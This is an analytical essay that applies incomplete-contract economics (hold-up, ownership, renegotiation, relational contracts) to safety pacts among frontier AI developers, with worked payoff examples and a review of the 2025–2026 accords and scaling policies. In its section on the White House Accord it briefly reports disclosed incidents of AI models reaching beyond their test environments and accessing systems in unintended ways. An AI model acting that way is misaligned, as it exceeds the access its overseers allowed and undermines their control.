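# Applying Incomplete-Contract Theory to Safety Pacts Among AI Developers

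## What incomplete-contract theory assumes and predicts

Incomplete-contract theory is the branch of economics that studies contracts that leave out some of the events that might occur or some of the actions the parties might take, often because nobody could later prove them to a court. Economists developed the theory in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly to explain why one company buys its supplier while another signs a contract with it, and who owns which machines. The more general question is what two parties can usefully promise each other when both will know if a promise is broken but neither can prove it.

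Rival AI developers face that question when they consider a safety pact, an arrangement in which each commits to limit, test or slow its work for safety, whether or not the arrangement is a legal contract. They might agree to pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development (work on the most capable models). A lab could well find out that a competitor has quietly gone ahead and still have no evidence to show a judge, so the theory seems to fit the problem. However, its founders had in mind two firms, a working court and an ordinary commercial contract, and labs that draft a pact may have none of these. Applying a result to a pact therefore requires knowing which of these assumptions the result depends on.

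An earlier paper, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), applies the theory to the problem of getting a machine to do what its designer wants. It compares an AI system's reward function, the score that training pushes the system to maximise, with an incomplete contract between designer and machine. The paper doesn't discuss promises between competing labs, but its overview of why contracts have gaps is useful here too.

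### Observable and verifiable

Economists measure real contracts against the complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes what each party gets for every action in every possible state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect the reasons people almost never write one: they fail to think of everything, drafting and gathering evidence cost money, and outsiders cannot check some facts at all. In his survey of the field, *Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (1999) sorts the usual reasons into unforeseen contingencies, the cost of writing and the cost of enforcing. He also concedes that the literature has no clear definition of an incomplete contract. In practice, each modeller rules out certain contracts and studies what the parties do with the rest, so a result can depend heavily on which contracts the modeller ruled out.

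The reason that matters most for a safety pact is the lack of proof. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Moore and Hart, 1988) assumes that the parties cannot describe the states of the world in enough detail for a court to establish afterwards which one occurred. This assumption separates observable facts, which the parties themselves know, from verifiable facts, which a party can prove to an outside body that can impose a consequence. Rubinstein and Wolinsky, in a footnote to their work on renegotiation, credit the distinction to Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart.

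Suppose two labs agree not to train any model above a certain size before a joint safety test, and one of them does so anyway. The other works this out from its rival's chip orders, its hiring and a sudden jump in the quality of its next product. The breach is then observable, but it isn't verifiable in court, because each of those signs has an innocent explanation. It might be verifiable to a different enforcer, such as an inspector with the right to read training logs, because verifiability depends on the enforcer as well as the fact.

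Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, reports a recent model by the economists Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry in which even tiny costs of drafting in advance make it best to write a coarse contract, while the costs of proving breach afterwards have no such effect. On that account, a vague phrase like "reasonable care" may only show that finer wording wasn't worth the cost of drafting, rather than that breach was hard to prove. However, their result concerns proof that costs money, and doesn't cover a lab that couldn't get proof at all.

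### Hold-up

The best-known problem with incomplete contracts arises before anyone breaks a promise. Suppose one lab can build a testing tool fitted to a second lab's models. The tool would cost 6 to build and save the second lab 10, and no other lab has a use for it. The two labs would gain 4 between them, so the tool is worth building.

The first lab spends 6 to build the tool, then negotiates a price with the second lab. It can't recover the 6 whether or not they agree. Without a deal, the tool is useless to the first lab and the second lab saves nothing, so a deal gives them 10 to divide. If they have equal bargaining power, each gets 5. The first lab would lose 1 overall, and because it foresees this, it doesn't build the tool.

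Economists call this hold-up, which means using the other side's sunk investment to extract better terms afterwards. It happens here even though nobody lies and the bargaining goes smoothly. The even split comes from the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that gives each side what it would have had without a deal plus half of what the deal adds. The result doesn't depend on an exactly even split, because the tool isn't worth building if the investor's share is anything below 60 percent.

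The labs can solve this by fixing a price of 7 in advance, if a court can tell a working tool from a dud. The builder then gains 1 and the second lab gains 3. If a court can't tell, the labs might use an arrangement that Tirole analyzes for a research unit and its customer. The builder presents a tool, and the second lab either buys it for 7 or refuses and pays nothing, with no renegotiation allowed. A good tool saves the second lab 10, so it will buy a good tool and refuse a bad one. The court only has to see whether the lab accepted.

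The contract works only if the ban on further dealing holds. Suppose the tool works and the second lab refuses it anyway. Both labs would then gain from a new bargain over the unused tool, which is worth 10, and they agree on a price of 5. Because the second lab expects this, it always refuses to pay 7. Replacing agreed terms with new ones that the parties prefer once events have unfolded is called renegotiation. Tirole shows that, in his example, when the parties can renegotiate, no contract, however elaborate, gives the innovator more than half of the value. An innovator who needs 60 percent is therefore no better off with a contract than without one.

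Economists haven't settled whether a court could refuse to let the parties renegotiate, and several of the predictions below depend on the answer. Tirole presents the argument as a dialogue. One side doubts that any court would forbid a voluntary deal that makes everyone better off, and adds that the parties could disguise the new trade anyway. The other side replies that courts send people to jail even when doing so no longer benefits anyone, and that a court willing to enforce a contract could also enforce its ban on later deals.

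### Who controls the assets

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) argues that parties who can't write down what each should do can still write down who owns what. In its simplest illustration, a publisher hires a printer to produce a set number of copies. The contract doesn't cover a second print run, which then turns out to be profitable. Whoever owns the press decides whether to use it for the second run. The owner has residual control rights, the power to decide everything about an asset that no contract has given away.

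A contract could list specific rights instead of assigning ownership if the list could be short. Grossman and Hart imagine a power station next to a coal mine. The station's boiler tolerates some impurities in the coal but not others, and there are too many possible impurities to cover in the contract. Once high ash content proves to be the problem, the station can order coal from a cleaner seam if it owns the mine. If the mine owns the station instead, it can have the boiler modified.

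Their formal model has two firms, each with one manager. At the start the managers allocate ownership and make investments that no court can verify. Later each owner may decide how to use its assets, but first the two managers bargain, reach the decision that is best for both together and split the gain evenly. Write $B_i$ for manager $i$'s benefit net of investment costs and $a_i$ for that manager's investment. Each manager then invests up to the point where

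$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial B_i}{\partial a_i}\Big|_{\text{no deal}}+\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial B_i}{\partial a_i}\Big|_{\text{deal}}=0,$$

whereas the best investment for the pair would set the second derivative alone to zero. Half of the manager's attention goes to strengthening a fallback position that never comes about. Ownership matters because it determines the fallback.

Suppose the testing tool runs only on a certain computing cluster, and whoever controls the cluster can get 4 from the tool without the other lab. If the builder controls it, the builder is assured of 4 and takes half of the remaining 6, for a total of 7. That covers the building cost of 6, so the tool gets built. If the second lab controls the cluster, the builder gets only 3, which doesn't cover the cost.

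Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, extend the idea to employees and to more than two people. They narrow ownership to the power to exclude others from the asset. In their example, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that a rich passenger values at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the passenger, expects a third of 240, or 80, and so doesn't learn the cuisine. If the passenger owns the yacht, the chef doesn't need this particular skipper, since others can be hired. The chef then expects half, or 120, and learns the cuisine.

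Control doesn't always belong with the investor, though. In a variant of the story, the skipper can also make an investment that only the passenger values. If either the chef or the skipper owns the yacht, the other won't invest. Both invest if the passenger owns it, even though he has invested nothing, because he is the one person they both need.

### Four assumptions

These results rest on the assumptions that a court enforces the contract, that there are two parties, that each party is a single rational decision-maker, and that the contract is lawful and falls within one legal order. The founders spend little time on these assumptions, which is reasonable for a contract between a power station and a coal mine.

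The theory relies on courts more than it appears to. Even in the hold-up example, a court has to make the second lab pay the agreed price of 5 for the tool, and the transfer of ownership needs a court too. Scott, in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, objects that the economists' mechanisms depend on perfect, costless enforcement, while real courts often lack the information to judge what the parties did. Tirole makes a similar admission about his own field. Judges may skimp on reading the file, lack the background to follow it, prefer their own principles to the contract's terms, or collude with one of the parties.

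The assumption that there are only two parties has more exceptions within the theory than any other. Grossman and Hart's model has two managers, but Hart and Moore's has any number of agents, who divide the gains by the Shapley value. This formula gives each agent a share based on what it adds, on average, to the groups it might join. So a pact with five signatories is no reason to dismiss the whole theory. However, the formula assumes that everyone joins the agreement, and competing labs can stay out.

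Grossman and Hart assume that each firm is run by one manager who receives the full return from its activities, which they call an extreme assumption. This leaves out shareholders, boards and dissenting engineers. The theory also demands a lot of the manager's rationality. Tirole points out that people in these models may be unable to describe future events, yet they know what payoffs to expect and how likely they are. He doubts that this holds for truly unforeseen events, where each side reasons from its own past experience and the two sides will probably reach different views. Two labs trying to estimate the value of slowing down are in roughly that position.

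Legality gets the least attention. Grossman and Hart mention in a footnote that the law may forbid penalties for cancelling a contract, but set the possibility aside. The assumption of a single legal order comes up in Tirole's dialogue, where the sceptic thinks it unrealistic that the parties could rule out every side agreement lodged with another court or arbitrator. If they can't, a ban on renegotiation will do little to stop them from renegotiating.

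### Seven predictions

One can draw seven predictions from the models and the debates around them. Some are stronger than others, and two are in tension with each other.

1. Binding terms rest only on verifiable facts. A clause that says "each lab will pace" has legal force only so far as an outside body can tell pacing from racing, that is, from carrying on at full speed. A court may enforce a price, a delivery date or a transfer of shares without ever knowing whether anyone made an effort.

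2. Unverifiable investment is too low because of hold-up. The lab that didn't build the tool is the standard case. It has an exception in Grossman and Hart's own model, where a manager who controls both firms' assets can invest too much, because the investment also strengthens an already comfortable fallback. The shortfall is on the side without control.

3. Control of assets should go to the party whose unverifiable investment matters most. Grossman and Hart prove a clean version of this. If the decisions about both firms' assets hardly affect one manager, the other should control them all, and the outcome is then close to the best possible. The yacht's passenger is a reminder that an indispensable party may have the better claim.

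4. Parties renegotiate whatever is wasteful, so threats of waste do not bind. A refused tool doesn't stay on the shelf. In the same way, two labs might agree to shut down a shared cluster for a year if either of them cheats. Once one has cheated, both would rather keep it running, and both knew this when they signed.

5. Parties can make the facts that they both observe enforceable through structured reports to a court. The price of 7, to take or to leave, is a very simple device of this type. Tirole's summary of the research is that a court's inability to verify a fact is in general no obstacle so long as several parties know it.

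6. More verifiable information never makes a contract worse. The reasoning is that the parties can always write the contract they would have written without it. The support is thinner here than for the other predictions: Tirole gives a case in which an employer loses when a worker's results stop being verifiable, and one such case doesn't establish "never".

7. Payments can make any jointly beneficial deal acceptable to all. Grossman and Hart reason that when money can change hands, the best contract is whichever yields the largest total, since the parties can divide the total as they like. Any price between 6 and 10 leaves both labs better off than having no tool. The argument needs parties with enough money to pay.

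The first and fifth predictions are in tension. If reports to a court can reveal whatever the parties both know, then "observable but not verifiable" hardly restricts anybody, which undermines much of the theory. Critics pressed this point hard in the 1990s. Hart and Moore (1999) responded in *Foundations of incomplete contracts* with a model meant to give incompleteness a rigorous basis. As Tirole describes their example, a contract achieves the best outcome if the parties can bind themselves not to renegotiate and achieves nothing if they can't. So the first and fifth predictions hold under different conditions, and the fourth marks the boundary between them. Whether either prediction supports an argument about pacts depends on which condition applies.

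### Two labs and a court

The testing tool example was about investment, but the harder problem for a safety pact is restraint. A small example with invented numbers shows the problem. In each quarter a lab either paces (slows down) or races. It receives 4, plus 12 for every lab that paces, including itself, minus 18 if it paces. The 12 stands for the safety everyone gains when one lab paces, and the 18 for the competitive position that lab loses. With two labs, one lab's payoff is as follows.

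| | The other lab paces | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab paces | 10 | −2 |
| This lab races | 16 | 4 |

A lab gets 6 more by racing than by pacing, whatever the other lab does: 16 rather than 10 if the other paces, and 4 rather than −2 if it races. The difference is 6 because a lab that paces gives up 18 and gets back only 12. Its pacing also brings the other lab 12, so the two labs together gain 24 for the 18 given up. Both labs therefore prefer mutual pacing, at 10 each, to mutual racing, at 4 each. But with only one quarter to play and no enforcer, they both race.

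Now suppose the labs sign a contract to pace, and a court collects a penalty $F$ from any lab it finds racing. If racing can always be proved, a lab that races while the other paces gets $16-F$, whereas pacing would give it 10, so a penalty above 6 makes it pace. The same penalty works if the other lab races, because the gain from racing is also 6 in that case. Neither lab therefore has to rely on the other to act rationally.

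Proof usually does fail some of the time. Let the court establish a breach with probability $p$, and let the labs care about average payoffs. The penalty then has to satisfy

$$pF>6,\qquad\text{or}\qquad F>\frac{6}{p}.$$

The penalty must exceed 12 if proof succeeds half the time, and 60 if it succeeds one time in ten. Sixty is six times what a lab earns in a good quarter, and a judgment that large doesn't deter a lab that can't pay it.

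A court can also mistakenly fine a lab that paced. If it does so with probability $r$, racing adds only $p-r$ to the risk of a fine, and the condition becomes $(p-r)F>6$. With $p$ at one half and $r$ at one tenth, the penalty must exceed 15, and at 15 a lab that paces pays an average of 1.5 a quarter in mistaken fines. That leaves it 8.5, still well above 4, so the contract is worth signing. As $r$ approaches $p$, the required penalty grows without limit, because fines give labs no reason to pace if racing doesn't make a fine more likely.

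If breach cannot be proved at all, $p$ is zero, so the expected penalty is zero whether the contract sets the penalty at 12, 60 or any other figure. Both labs then race and get 4 each, even if each knows exactly what the other is doing.

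## Reading the pact: who promises what, to whom, and with what sanction

In the two-lab example, the expected penalty $pF$ is zero when nobody can prove a breach. It is also zero when the penalty $F$ is zero, even if the proof is perfect. Most of the safety pacts that AI companies signed or proposed in 2026 set no penalty. Before applying a result about contracts to one of these pacts, a reader should ask six questions about its text.

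1. Who promises? The signature may be a company's, an executive's or a government's, and a text can also describe duties for people who never signed it.
2. To whom? A named recipient has a reason to watch and some basis for complaint. A promise to the public at large usually gives nobody that role.
3. What act? "Will train no model above this size" names an act, while "recognizes the importance of" doesn't. It also helps to ask whether the act is restraint or only preparation for it.
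4. On what evidence? Someone has to see whether the promisor performed, and has to be able to show it to somebody else.
5. With what sanction? This means what the promisor loses under the terms of the document. Lost reputation or customers may matter too, but they come from outside it.
6. Who decides disputes? If the promisor decides, good evidence and a large penalty are worth little.

The contract in the two-lab example has an answer to all six questions. Each lab promises the other that it will pace for a quarter. A court establishes any breach with probability $p$, collects $F$ and settles disputes.

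### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The executives were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the document is two pages long, including the signatures.

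The companies promise to set up four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. First, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator separately assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the fixes.

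The four layers consist entirely of watching and checking. They set no limit on training, no level of capability at which a company must stop, and no minimum time for testing. A company could carry them out perfectly and still race in every quarter. The accord therefore leaves the payoffs in the two-lab table unchanged, and racing still brings a lab 6 more than pacing.

One clause goes further by promising a result. The companies undertake to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and the victim of a break-in can sometimes prove that one did. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. A breach of this clause would probably be easier to prove than any other breach of the accord, but the companies attached no consequence to it.

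Although the document carries seven signatures, its wording suggests that the companies made their safety commitments separately rather than to one another. The signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and that "each of our companies" is committed to the controls, whether or not the law comes to require them. No company's duty depends on what another does, so if Google dropped its auditor, Meta could not complain of a broken promise or be released from its own. The accord is best read as six parallel declarations to the president and the public, plus a single joint undertaking to meet regularly and work on standards and best practices. Hold-up theory starts from two parties who each give something up in exchange for what the other gives, and the accord contains no such exchange.

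The evidence stays mostly inside each company because the auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings or show them to the government or a competitor. An audit could therefore prove a failure to a company's own directors without any other lab knowing about it.

The accord also contains no sanction. Mascellino writes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump himself described it as "morally binding". According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and said that he would name an overseer. This arrangement could grow into a body that rules on disputes, but the accord doesn't give anyone that job. AP adds that the companies were already taking some of the steps, or had already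 promised to, so they may have to change little to comply.

The accord could still help a later pact. Auditors who already know a lab's systems could one day check a limit on training. The signatories also concede that it may make sense to turn the steps into law, and a statute could add the penalty that the accord lacks.

On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies to set dates. CNA (2026) reports the milestones from a White House statement:

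- By 31 December 2026, the companies form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, they have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, each company "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord.

The dates are an improvement because a journalist can find out whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December, whereas nobody can say on what day a control becomes "robust". However, the easily checked milestones concern how the company is organised, and the weakest verb is used for the meeting that would review overall compliance. CNA mentions no penalty for missing a date.

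### The Paris text

On 9 November, six weeks after the accord, governments and companies signed a second text at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The French presidency published it as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published it as a declaration. Published accounts differ on who signed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies, the extra company being Sakana AI. The text is open to new endorsements, which may explain some of the difference. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Of the accord's six companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI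 also signed the Paris text.

The pact's provisions vary a good deal in strength. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, which leaves a reluctant company plenty of room to limit such evaluation. They merely "acknowledge" the risk of safeguards being removed from open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify).

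The most concrete promise is to build fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down a model, including during training and internal use. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes this as a commitment to shut systems down when things go wrong, but the text only commits developers to having the switch. No clause specifies when they must use it, so a lab in the two-lab example could install one and never pace.

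The signatories go beyond the accord on evidence and outside authority. They agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format in a shared public repository. They also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Where a regulator can fine developers, a signatory that breaks these standards could face a real sanction, but that sanction comes from national law and would exist without the declaration. The clause requires nothing in countries that have no such standards.

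The text has no timetable and no penalty of its own. BetaKit says it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments, and Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc also points out that the signatories set no shared risk limits. Without them, a penalty clause would have been hard to apply, because a signatory could dispute whether it had taken too much risk.

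### A standards body and a plan for pacing

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been working on a standards body that would be closer to an enforcer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July called for a US organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. The proposal is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

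The planned body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says it would probably set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. What enforcement powers it would have has not yet been decided. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

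Losing federal oversight probably matters more than anything else in the plan. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the business because federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to belong to it, and a federal agency supervises how it uses that power. A lab that disliked a ruling by a purely voluntary authority could resign. It would stay only if membership benefited it more than the ruling hurt it, and the founders haven't said what would make membership that valuable.

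None of these bodies or texts commits anyone to pacing. The closest proposal is Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September. The law firm Holland & Knight sets out its three steps. In the first, independent evaluators from organisations such as METR, which tests frontier models, work inside a company with access much like an employee's. They verify its safety practices and report incidents as they happen. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits. The third extends coordination to non-democratic governments, with verified compliance and international inspection.

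The second step is structured like a proper contingent contract. Holland & Knight describe checkpoints at which a model that shows a given capability, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate, must pass specified alignment certifications before its developer goes further. The parties would write down the contingency in advance, and an evaluator could establish whether it had occurred. Amodei also suggests limits on training compute (the computing power used to train a model), on the structure of training runs and on the use of AI to improve AI. So far these are proposals in an essay, and nobody has promised anything under the second or third step. Amodei thinks the second may need government mediation or an antitrust waiver. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk joined his call on the day he published it, but that doesn't settle what their companies will do at a checkpoint.

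### Promises the promisor can rewrite

Companies also make promises on their own, some of which depend on what rivals do. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expects to slow or pause if other developers verifiably do the same. "Expects" is weaker than "will", but a conditional promise can still be powerful, as the two-lab example shows.

Suppose lab A announces that it will pace if lab B verifiably paces, and will race otherwise. B chooses first. If A keeps its word and B can always prove what it did, B gets 10 by pacing and 4 by racing, so both labs pace with no court and no penalty. Now suppose that B, having paced, can prove it only with probability $q$, and that A never mistakes racing for pacing. B then gets 10 when the proof succeeds and −2 when it fails, and pacing is worthwhile only if

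$$10q-2(1-q)>4,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q>\frac{1}{2}.$$

So a conditional promise doesn't need perfect verification, but in this example proof has to succeed more than half the time. One lab also has to go first. If each lab promises to pace once the other does, both can race indefinitely without breaking their word.

The more serious problem arises after B has paced. A would then get 10 by keeping its promise and 16 by racing. If A can still rewrite its policy, it gains 6 by doing so and leaves B with −2. B can anticipate this, so it races from the start, and both end up with 4.

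A party to a contract can't change its terms without the other side's consent. If both labs are pacing and one switches to racing, it gains 6 and the other loses 12. The lab that wants to switch can't offer a large enough payment out of its gain to win consent, so the contract stays as it is. A company can revise its own policy without anyone's consent, which limits the prediction that parties will renegotiate wasteful terms. Renegotiation removes terms that both sides would rather be without, whereas unilateral revision removes terms that have become a burden to their author, even when the other side loses more than the author gains.

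In April 2025, OpenAI added a right of this kind to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the change didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, but OpenAI itself judges whether these conditions are met.

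The clause is defensible because a lab that paces while the other races gets −2, and no company will accept that indefinitely. The clause may also deter a rival from racing, since a lab that races gets 16 only while its competitor paces, and 4 once the competitor stops. But one careless release by the least cautious developer could lead a more cautious one to loosen its safeguards.

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect and dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anyone who had relied on the old pledge could criticise the change but could not block it or claim damages.

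A company can still have good reason to revise its policy, because commitments about a fast-moving technology go out of date, and revising in public at least lets its rivals know about the change. But the timing of the announcement makes a large difference. If A had to announce any change before B chose, B would race too, and A would get 4 from its revision instead of 16. A policy with a binding notice period would be much closer to a contract than one its author can change overnight, provided someone other than the author could enforce the notice period.

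### How companies kept the 2023 commitments

The White House Accord has a direct predecessor in the voluntary commitments on AI safety, security and trust that the Biden administration published in July 2023. Sixteen companies eventually signed them. Among other things, they promised to test security internally and externally, and to make progress on sharing information and on technology for detecting AI-generated content. As with the accord, each company made its promise to the White House and the public, and faced no penalty for breaking it.

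After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they still intended to keep the commitments, for its article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Only some explicitly said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. FedScoop found some evidence that the commitments had pushed companies to report on their progress, but thought it unclear whether they had done the work because of the pledge. The same doubt applies to any later count of kept promises, because a company may have promised what it was going to do anyway.

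In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. On the commitment to secure model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy), the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

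A low score here doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke its promise, because the researchers could grade only what companies had published. A company that guarded its weights well but didn't disclose this would have scored zero, and the commitments gave outsiders no way to distinguish it from one that had done nothing. The accord's signatories have since added auditors and deadlines, which should help, but future researchers would have much the same problem if an auditor reported only to the board.

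### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who promises | To whom | What act | On what evidence | Sanction in the text | Who decides disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies, each for itself | The president and the public | Internal controls, internal checks, outside audit, board oversight | Reports to each company's own board | None | Nobody named |
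| Paris text, November 2026 | Governments and companies | One another and the public, loosely | Disclose risks, support evaluation, install shutdown mechanisms | Outside evaluations, with non-sensitive findings published | None of its own; national law may supply one | National authorities, for their own standards |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, if they launch it | The authority, presumably | Follow standards on testing, incident reports and audits | Certified auditors | Not yet set out | Not yet set out |
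| Amodei's first step | Anthropic | The public | Admit embedded evaluators | The evaluators' own access and reports | None stated | Nobody named |
| Amodei's second and third steps | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Capability checkpoints and development limits, later worldwide | Certification and inspection | Not yet set out | Not yet set out |
| *When AI builds itself*, June 2026 | Anthropic | The public | Slow or pause if others do | Verified slowing by others | None | Anthropic |
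| OpenAI's adjustment clause, April 2025 | OpenAI | The public | Keep safeguards, unless a rival releases without comparable ones | OpenAI's own assessment | None | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, from February 2026 | Anthropic | The public | Earlier pledge to pause withdrawn | Anthropic's own assessment | None | Anthropic |
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies, each for itself | The White House and the public | Security testing, information sharing, detection of AI-generated content | Whatever each company published | None | Nobody named |

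## Finding what can stand in for the court

Most of the pacts compared above set no sanction, so in the two-lab example both labs would race. But businesses keep many promises that no court would enforce. A supplier may work through the weekend to rescue a customer's order, even though the contract doesn't require it, because it wants next year's orders too. Economists call this kind of understanding a relational contract. It is self-enforcing because each party would lose more than it gained by breaking it. In a safety pact, the loss of future cooperation would have to replace the penalty $F$.

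### Promises kept for the sake of later dealings

The theory grew out of a problem about pay. A manager can see that an employee was helpful and inventive, but no court can measure helpfulness, so the employee can't sue for a bonus promised in return for it. *The Existence of Self-Enforcing Implicit Contracts* (Bull, 1987) proves in a simple model that the employer's reputation inside the firm, rather than in the wider labour market, can still make such a promise hold.

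Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, reduced the idea to a condition that one can check with numbers. After a good performance, the firm can pay the bonus $b$ or keep the money. If it keeps the money, the worker never trusts it again, and the firm loses an expected profit of $V(b)$ in every later period. At an interest rate of $r$ per period, an income of 1 a period starting next period is worth $1/r$ today, so the firm pays only if

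$$\frac{V(b)}{r}\ge b.$$

In their numerical illustration, a success is worth 1 to the firm and the ideal bonus is also 1. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the firm can credibly promise the whole bonus. At 7 percent it can promise about 0.89, and at 10 percent it can't credibly promise any bonus. So as future gains become worth less today, a self-enforcing promise may shrink a little and then fail.

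The same three economists later applied the idea to dealings between firms in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001). In their model, a supplier and its customer could each sometimes profit from breaking their understanding. The understanding holds if their greatest combined temptation is no larger than the present value of what the relationship yields above their best alternative. Only the combined temptation matters because a fixed payment can shift gains to whichever side needs more reason to stay. The safety pacts of 2026 include no such payments, so the pact has to be worth keeping for each lab individually.

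In *Relational Incentive Contracts*, Levin (2003) found that the best self-enforcing contracts can often use the same terms in every period, and that when the worker's effort is hidden, these contracts need only two levels of pay. The parties in Levin's model pay each other, and competing labs may not, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But it gives some reason to think that a simple rule such as "pace as long as the other lab paces" loses little compared with a long schedule of graduated responses.

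### The two labs without a court

Suppose the two labs agree to pace in every quarter, and each will race permanently once it finds that the other has raced. Let $d$ be the discount factor, the value a lab places today on a payoff of 1 next quarter. Let $L$ be the detection lag, the number of quarters between a breach and the other lab's response.

A lab that keeps the pact gets 10 every quarter. A lab that breaks it gets 16 for $L$ quarters while the other still paces, and then 4 in every quarter after that. Averaged over time, with later quarters counting for less, keeping the pact is at least as good if

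$$10\ \ge\ 16\,(1-d^L)+4\,d^L,\qquad\text{or}\qquad d^L\ge\frac{1}{2}.$$

The threshold is one-half because cheating gains the lab 6 in each quarter before the response and loses it 6 in each quarter afterwards, so the quarters after the response must carry at least half of the total weight to deter cheating. More generally, if a lab gets $K$ by keeping the pact, $B$ by breaking it unnoticed, and $X$ once the pact has collapsed, the condition is $d^L\ge (B-K)/(B-X)$.

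Impatience is only part of what makes the future count for less. The race might also end, for instance because a government takes over frontier development or a company outside the pact wins. Baker and colleagues point out that one can treat an uncertain end as a higher discount rate, as if the parties tossed a coin after each period and stopped on heads. Let $h$ be the chance that the race ends before the next quarter, and let impatience alone reduce the value of next quarter's payoffs to 0.95. Then $d=0.95\,(1-h)$, and the pact holds under these conditions:

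| Detection lag | Lowest discount factor at which both pace | Highest tolerable chance per quarter that the race ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.50 | 47% |
| 2 quarters | 0.71 | 26% |
| 4 quarters | 0.84 | 11.5% |
| 8 quarters | 0.92 | 3.5% |
| 14 quarters | 0.952 | None: the pact fails even if the race never ends |

A chance of 11.5 percent a quarter comes to about 39 percent over a year. If a lab thinks the race is more likely than that to end within a year, a pact with a four-quarter lag won't hold the lab. Halving the lag to two quarters raises that limit to about 69 percent, and labs can probably change the lag more easily than they can change how long the race will last.

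The detection lag includes the time the other lab needs to discover a breach, become convinced it happened, decide what to do and rebuild its capacity to race. If that lab has cancelled its chip orders and let a training team go, it may need a year before its racing hurts the cheater. A pact that requires its members to dismantle their capacity to race therefore lengthens the lag, even if everyone learns of a breach immediately.

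### When the future runs out

The arrangement fails if its end date is known. Baker and colleagues describe how this happens when employment lasts only one period, or when a firm with a limited life reaches its last period. The firm won't pay the bonus, the worker foresees this and makes no effort, and so the firm doesn't hire the worker.

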